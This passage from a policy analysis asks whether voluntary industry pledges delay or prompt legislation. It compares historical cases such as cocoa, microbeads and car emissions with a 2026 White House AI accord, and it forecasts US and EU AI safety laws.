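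There is better evidence that the accord gave Republican leaders something to offer in place of a law. When asked outside the White House about regulation, Johnson committed to no legislation and praised the companies' "statement of principles". Vice President JD Vance talked that day about working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. But Johnson also said that agreement in Congress was "elusive", Trump had promised that morning never to stifle the technology, and both men opposed regulation before the companies signed.

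Other senators drew different conclusions from the companies' actions. Thom Tillis, a Republican, thought the industry could work out which rules it could accept and legislators could learn from them, perhaps through some form of certification. Andy Kim, a Democrat, praised steps some companies had taken and also supported Warner's bill. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, doubted that companies preparing record share offerings would restrain themselves. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing before release. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had been pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

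The accord's effect on later bills is still unknown. Warner promised to keep pushing, and the deadlines fall just as a new Congress begins work, so legislators will be able to see whether the companies have carried out their promises. Other federal arrangements are harder to debate or codify because legislators haven't read them. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still asking the White House in October about an AI framework it had not made public.

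### The fight over state laws

A federal pledge would matter more if Congress also removed the state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating new language to block state enforcement that November. Congress left it out of the annual defence bill.

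Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An agency can sue a state or withhold money, but federal preemption ultimately requires a valid federal law.

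In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, in return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

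A Senate draft in September went further on safety. It would have legally required developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care) and allowed the government to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

| Proposal | Binding federal safety duties | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|
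| House ban, May 2025 | None | Most suspended for ten years |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Audits of four developers twice a year | Laws on AI development frozen for three years |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care, and power to block unsafe models | Overridden |
| Warner's bill, September 2026 | Access 45 days before release, and enforceable standards | Apparently left in place, judging by Cruz's objection |
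| White House accord, September 2026 | None | Left in place |

The microbead act also overrode state laws, but its sponsor could say that it was stricter than any of them. That would be true of some of these proposals, but plainly not of the first, the 2025 ban. If Congress had passed it, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could not have operated as they do, and developers would again have been bound mainly by their own promises.

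State attorneys general have used their existing powers to defend state authority over AI. In November 2025, 36 of them asked Congress to reject preemption. The next month, 42 wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about chatbots that encourage delusions or harm users by flattering them. They demanded outside audits and a procedure for reporting incidents, and warned that the companies might already be breaking state law. California had enacted SB 53 without an audit requirement two months earlier, and the six companies promised Trump audits nine months later.

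### What developers request and what they oppose

Two weeks before the accord, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described how Trump and Congress were resisting industry leaders' warnings. Those calls should be taken seriously, since Anthropic has backed particular bills. But a company can favour regulation in general and still oppose most of the laws legislators propose.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the Senate that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. In March 2025 the company proposed instead that developers work with the federal government voluntarily and receive protection from state laws in return. This is the clearest statement by any developer that a voluntary arrangement should replace binding rules. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

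Industry money has also gone into elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose state regulation it considers excessive. Its first target was Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, and a year later signed the White House accord on OpenAI's behalf.

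Anthropic has spent on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state laws. Even so, the company bargained over SB 1047 and, in 2026, over Adam's Law.

These positions make more sense when compared with what developers already do. A duty to publish a framework would change little for OpenAI or Anthropic, while a regulator with power to delay a release could make them lose a lead over competitors. As state laws multiply, developers also have more reason to want a federal law and to settle its terms before the politics turn against them. Within days of the accord, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic-controlled Congress.

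## What separates the two outcomes, and which one AI resembles

Pledges have most clearly delayed or replaced a law when the people who could pass it agreed to wait, as they did with cocoa, car emissions and Germany's climate declaration. The table compares 13 cases on this condition and five others. Its last row is the White House accord of 2026, whose effect on legislation nobody can judge yet. The table leaves out cases such as police facial recognition, where the companies' promises probably made little difference to any law. The "law's backers" include officials and legislators as well as campaigners.

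| Case and result | Share of industry pledged | Law threatened at the time | Pledged firms gain from binding rivals | Outsiders can check | Law's backers agreed to hold off | Another government can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US microbeads: law | Largest firms | No | Some | Yes | No | Yes, states |
| US cage-free eggs: laws in eight states | Many large buyers | In some states | Their suppliers do | Partly | Only in return for a law | Yes, states |
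| EU timber: law | Some large retailers | No | Yes | Partly | No | Rarely |
| EU deforestation: law, not yet applied | Many brands, too few buyers | No | Some | Hardly | No | Rarely |
| Chatbots and children, California: law | A few large developers | Yes | Some | Partly | Only in return for a law | Yes, states |
| AI safety frameworks, US states: laws | Most leading developers | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, states |
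| Australian microbeads: no national law | Nearly all | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes, ministers | Yes, states |
| Brazilian soy: no law | About 90 per cent of the trade | No | Yes | Yes | No | In part, the EU |
| US cocoa: no law | Most large firms | Yes | No | No | Yes, the sponsors | Not for 20 years |
| US chemical plant security: weaker law, later | Trade body's members | Yes | No sign of it | No | No | Yes, states |
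| German climate declaration: rule dropped, tax delayed | Main associations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, ministers | In part, the EU |
| EU car emissions: law, later | Nearly all | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, the Commission | Only by taxing cars |
| English public health: one law late, one never | Part of each industry | No | Little | Partly | No | Yes, Scotland |
| White House AI accord: unknown | Six developers | Yes | Some | Partly | No | Yes, states and the EU |

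### Which conditions fit the results

In 12 of the 13 known results, the outcome matches whether pledged firms stood to gain from a law binding their rivals. Brazilian soy is the exception. No other condition fits as many results, but this column is also the least trustworthy, because the main evidence that a firm stood to gain is that it spoke up for a law, and firms rarely do that until a law is on its way. The pattern still makes sense, since many of the retailers and cosmetics firms had already begun to change when legislators took up the subject, while the carmakers and chocolate companies had only promised to.

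In 10 of the 13 cases, the outcome matches whether the law's backers agreed to hold off, which anyone could have observed at the time. The backers who did hold off were officials or legislators in all four cases. Campaigners who suspend their own efforts can more easily start again, as the Humane Society did after the national hen bill failed. But Ohio, where the group gave up a ballot measure in 2010, still has no ban on selling caged eggs.

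Laws also followed more often when part of an industry had stayed out of the pledge. This pattern holds in 10 to 12 of the 13 cases, depending on whether the largest American cosmetics firms and the leading AI developers count as most of their industries or only part. In the experiments, too, officials lost interest in a strict law once every company had joined. But a government that gives up a law in exchange for a pledge usually asks the whole industry to sign, so broad pledges and government agreements to hold off on a law tend to occur together, and 13 cases are too few to separate their effects.

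In most of the cases where a pledge delayed a law, companies faced the threat of one. This is partly true by definition, because a pledge can't delay a law that nobody is trying to pass.

The last two conditions do not predict whether a law follows, but they affect what happens later. Official figures showed that the carmakers would miss their target, which gave the Commission grounds to legislate. In cocoa, nobody could check the original promise, and its meaning changed. A second government can also end a long delay, as two Australian states did with microbeads and Scotland did with alcohol prices.

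Three cases don't fit this pattern well. Nobody agreed to hold off a law on Amazon soy, and the traders would have gained from one, but farming interests in Brazil's Congress were too strong for one to pass. English ministers already disliked regulation before any company signed the Responsibility Deal. In California, companies announced new protections for children while two bills were pending, which should have helped them avoid a law, but they avoided the stricter bill for only a year and then accepted much of it.

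### How much 13 cases can show

If none of the six conditions mattered, and each had a 50 per cent chance of matching any given result, there would still be about a 44 per cent chance that at least one of them matched 10 or more of the 13 results or contradicted 10 or more.

The choice of cases also weakens the comparison. People remember the cocoa protocol because it failed and the microbead ban because it passed, but few historians write about a pledge that a company quietly kept in a country where nobody had proposed a law. Whoever decided what counted as "some" or "partly" already knew the results. Every case in the table includes a pledge, so none shows what would have happened without one. The conditions are best used as questions to ask about a new pledge.

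### The shadow of hierarchy

One view in political science is that industries regulate themselves properly only when they fear that government will otherwise do it for them. Political scientists call that fear the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the government's power to give orders. Heritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, applied the idea to self-regulation by European industry. On this view, the threat of a law has to be credible and last as long as the pledge does.

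Self-regulation can fail even under a credible threat of legislation. Niclas Meyer examined a failed attempt in Europe's intermodal transport industry, which moves containers between ships, trains and lorries. Meyer calls the failure puzzling because the European Commission had threatened to legislate, the industry believed the threat, and public bodies had considerable control over the private negotiations.

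The threat of a law can also produce promises that firms make only for show. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that were subject to the Clean Air Act and had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

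These plants had promised to obey an existing law, whereas most pledges go beyond the law. But the study helps explain why nearly every company can sign a pledge under threat and still change little. A company that signs only because a bill is pending has no reason to keep its pledge once the bill dies, unless somebody keeps checking.

Whether self-regulation works and whether a law follows are separate questions. Australia's voluntary microbead phase-out worked, and no national ban followed. The carmakers' and the cocoa industry's pledges both failed, but by then only the carmakers still faced a serious threat of a law.

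The 2026 AI accord looks weak because no official can enforce it. Short and Toffel's results suggest that it will have the least effect on the developers with the worst records.

### A forecast for AI

The percentages in this table are judgements about the chance that a binding law passes by the end of 2028. They cannot be calculated with a formula from 13 earlier cases.

| Demand | US states | Congress | European Union |
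|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety policies | Already law in three states; 85 per cent that more follow | 45 per cent | Developers must already give them to officials |
| Outside audits | Already law in Illinois; 65 per cent that another state follows | 40 per cent | Outside evaluation already expected, with exceptions |
| Testing by outsiders or officials before release | 25 per cent | 25 per cent | Already expected, with exceptions |
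| Limits on capability or pace | 10 per cent | 5 per cent for a general limit, 20 per cent for an emergency power to stop a model | 5 per cent for a general limit |

At the state level, AI resembles the egg case more than the cocoa case. Leading developers already publish safety frameworks, no legislature has agreed to hold off on regulating, and states can copy laws that other states have already passed. In the newest example, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the bill as modelled on the laws in California and New York.

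The Illinois law goes further than either of them in one respect. It requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). The law came almost three months before six companies pledged to President Trump that they would hire outside auditors.

Testing before release is less likely to become state law, because a state would need specialist staff and the power to delay a product sold nationwide. Both chambers of New York's legislature passed a bill that banned dangerous releases, but the governor removed the ban.

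The forecast for the states could prove wrong if Congress overrides their laws. The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 shows how this could weaken protection even while adding federal duties. According to a question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), it would have overridden part of a California law that requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. A federal agency would have written voluntary standards instead, so a legal requirement would have become voluntary again.

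### Why Congress is harder to predict

The figures for Congress assume a 50 per cent chance that it passes some binding law on the most capable models by the end of 2028. If it does, the law has perhaps a 90 per cent chance of requiring published safety policies, 80 per cent of requiring audits, 50 per cent of requiring testing or official access before release, and 40 per cent of including an emergency power to stop a model. Halving each of these gives the percentages in the table.

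Legislators already have a detailed bill to work from. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned their draft into the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce the act. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's activities if there were an imminent risk of catastrophe.

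The dispute over state laws could still stop the federal bill from passing. The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it unless it is changed to override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July version would also override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

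The White House accord may make a federal law less likely. Like the cocoa protocol, it has no penalties, and companies signed it while a bill was before the Senate. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But unlike Harkin and Engel, who signed the cocoa protocol, Senator Warner has not accepted the accord as a substitute for his bill. States can also act on AI, whereas they could do little about farms in Ivory Coast. The closest match is the carmakers' agreement, though the Commission promised a law if the carmakers failed, and the White House has made no such promise.

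The chance of a law may be less than even. Trump can veto a bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. When reporters asked him why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call. A Democratic Congress might also refuse to override state laws, the one concession that would win over Republicans and many companies. Either obstacle could block a law even without the accord, so the absence of a law would not by itself be evidence that the accord prevented one.

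### Europe, and limits on capability

The EU has already turned the companies' frameworks into legal duties, but it may not keep or enforce them. There is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that the main safety duties on developers will still be in force at the end of 2028, but only about a 35 per cent chance that the Commission will have fined a developer for breaching them by then. The best reason for pessimism is that the EU's timber law has been enforced unevenly and its deforestation law has been delayed twice.

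A general limit on how capable AI may become, or how fast it may advance, is the least likely demand to become law anywhere. Governments can most easily codify a practice that companies already follow, and no leading developer has stopped building more capable AI. Anthropic came closest by promising to hold back training if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Giving governments the power to stop a particular model is more realistic. The Commission can already require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bring American law closer to that.

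The forecast that limits are unlikely could be badly wrong. A company that wants to slow down but fears losing its lead has an unusually strong reason to want a law that binds everyone, and Demis Hassabis has said he would favour a pause if everyone joined. A serious accident could add public alarm to that desire for a law. Senator Brian Schatz told reporters in September that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, according to Roll Call.

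### Where the comparison with other industries breaks down

There are very few leading AI developers. Australia's microbead phase-out needed 53 companies, while the White House accord needed only six. A government can therefore use a single meeting to get a promise that appears to cover the whole industry, although an American pledge never covers developers in other countries.

AI practice also changes much faster than farming or cosmetics. A rule giving each hen one square foot of space will mean the same thing in 20 years, but a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations could soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones. According to a release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, the FRONTIER Act instead covers developers based on how much they invest in AI research and development. Legislators can also require companies to follow their own frameworks, as California did, but the companies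 can then rewrite the rules. Fast change is a good reason to let officials update the details of a law, but a weaker reason to have no law, because voluntary frameworks also go out of date.

The worst harms that AI safety laws address haven't happened, so campaigners can't photograph them as they could caged hens or children working on cocoa farms. Legislators may therefore act mainly after smaller incidents, such as the hacking attacks of summer 2026. A pledge made just after an incident could delay a law more than the same pledge made in a quiet year, because public attention may have moved on by the time anyone can judge the pledge.

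Opponents of AI regulation can point to rivalry between countries, an argument egg producers never had. Senator Cruz presented AI as a race with China when he objected to Warner's bill. The argument is strongest against rules that would slow developers, and much weaker against a requirement to publish a document. Opponents could make it even if no company had made a pledge, so it is another reason not to blame pledges for every failed bill.

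Developers also ask for rules more openly than most industries do. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI asked Congress in a June 2026 blueprint to write the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. This request is much more specific than a chief executive's general call for regulation, but it is still a request for one national rule, like the one the cosmetics industry made over microbeads. Support for a federal law that let states go further would be better evidence that a developer wants stronger rules.

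### How to word a demand

Campaigners could ask a company to support a law as part of its pledge. That support would be worth having even if the rest of the pledge had to be somewhat weaker. Suppose a pledge does 40 units of good, a law would do 100, and the law has a 20 per cent chance of passing. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52. If the company's support raised the chance to 30 per cent, campaigners could accept a pledge that did a fifth less good (32 units) and still do slightly better (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 32 = 52.4).

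Nobody has measured how much a company's support helps a bill pass, and it may help very little when the bill divides the parties. But European retailers helped win a ban on illegal timber, and Dana and Nadler's studies suggest that a company's example can sway conservatives.

The clause has to say what the law must contain. A promise to "support sensible regulation" would let a company back a bill with a loophole, as cosmetics firms did in Illinois, or one that overrides stronger state laws. A more useful version might read:

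> The company will publicly support a law that makes this pledge binding on all developers. It will not fund groups that oppose such a law, and it will not support any federal law that overrides stricter state rules.

The ban on funding matters because companies often leave opposition to their trade associations. A company may reply that it can't promise to support a bill it hasn't seen. Campaigners could then ask it to support three or four provisions instead, such as annual audits, publication of the results and fines for false statements.

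In return, campaigners should offer only to end the boycott or the protests. If a company wants them to stop seeking a law, they should agree only in exchange for another law, as happened with eggs in Colorado. Legislators who agree to wait should first pass a law that takes effect if the company misses its deadline.

The deadline should apply to the result. The White House accord now has a date for hiring auditors, but Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also promised only to "aim" to hold a board committee's first review by the end of January. A demand that each company publish its auditor's findings by 30 June 2027 would give legislators a result to judge.

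A pledge should also define its terms well enough for a legislature to copy them. Otherwise their meaning may shift, as the meaning of "certification" did in the cocoa protocol. An AI company that promises "independent testing" could choose a tester it pays, give that tester a week and publish nothing. Campaigners can prevent this by stating who may test, how much access they get and what the company must publish.

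The hardest choice is whether to seek a pledge from the last company, since a holdout may help preserve the case for a law. With AI, though, a single careless developer could do much of the harm, so campaigners would do better to win pledges from as many developers as they can and have each one state publicly that its pledge is no substitute for a law.
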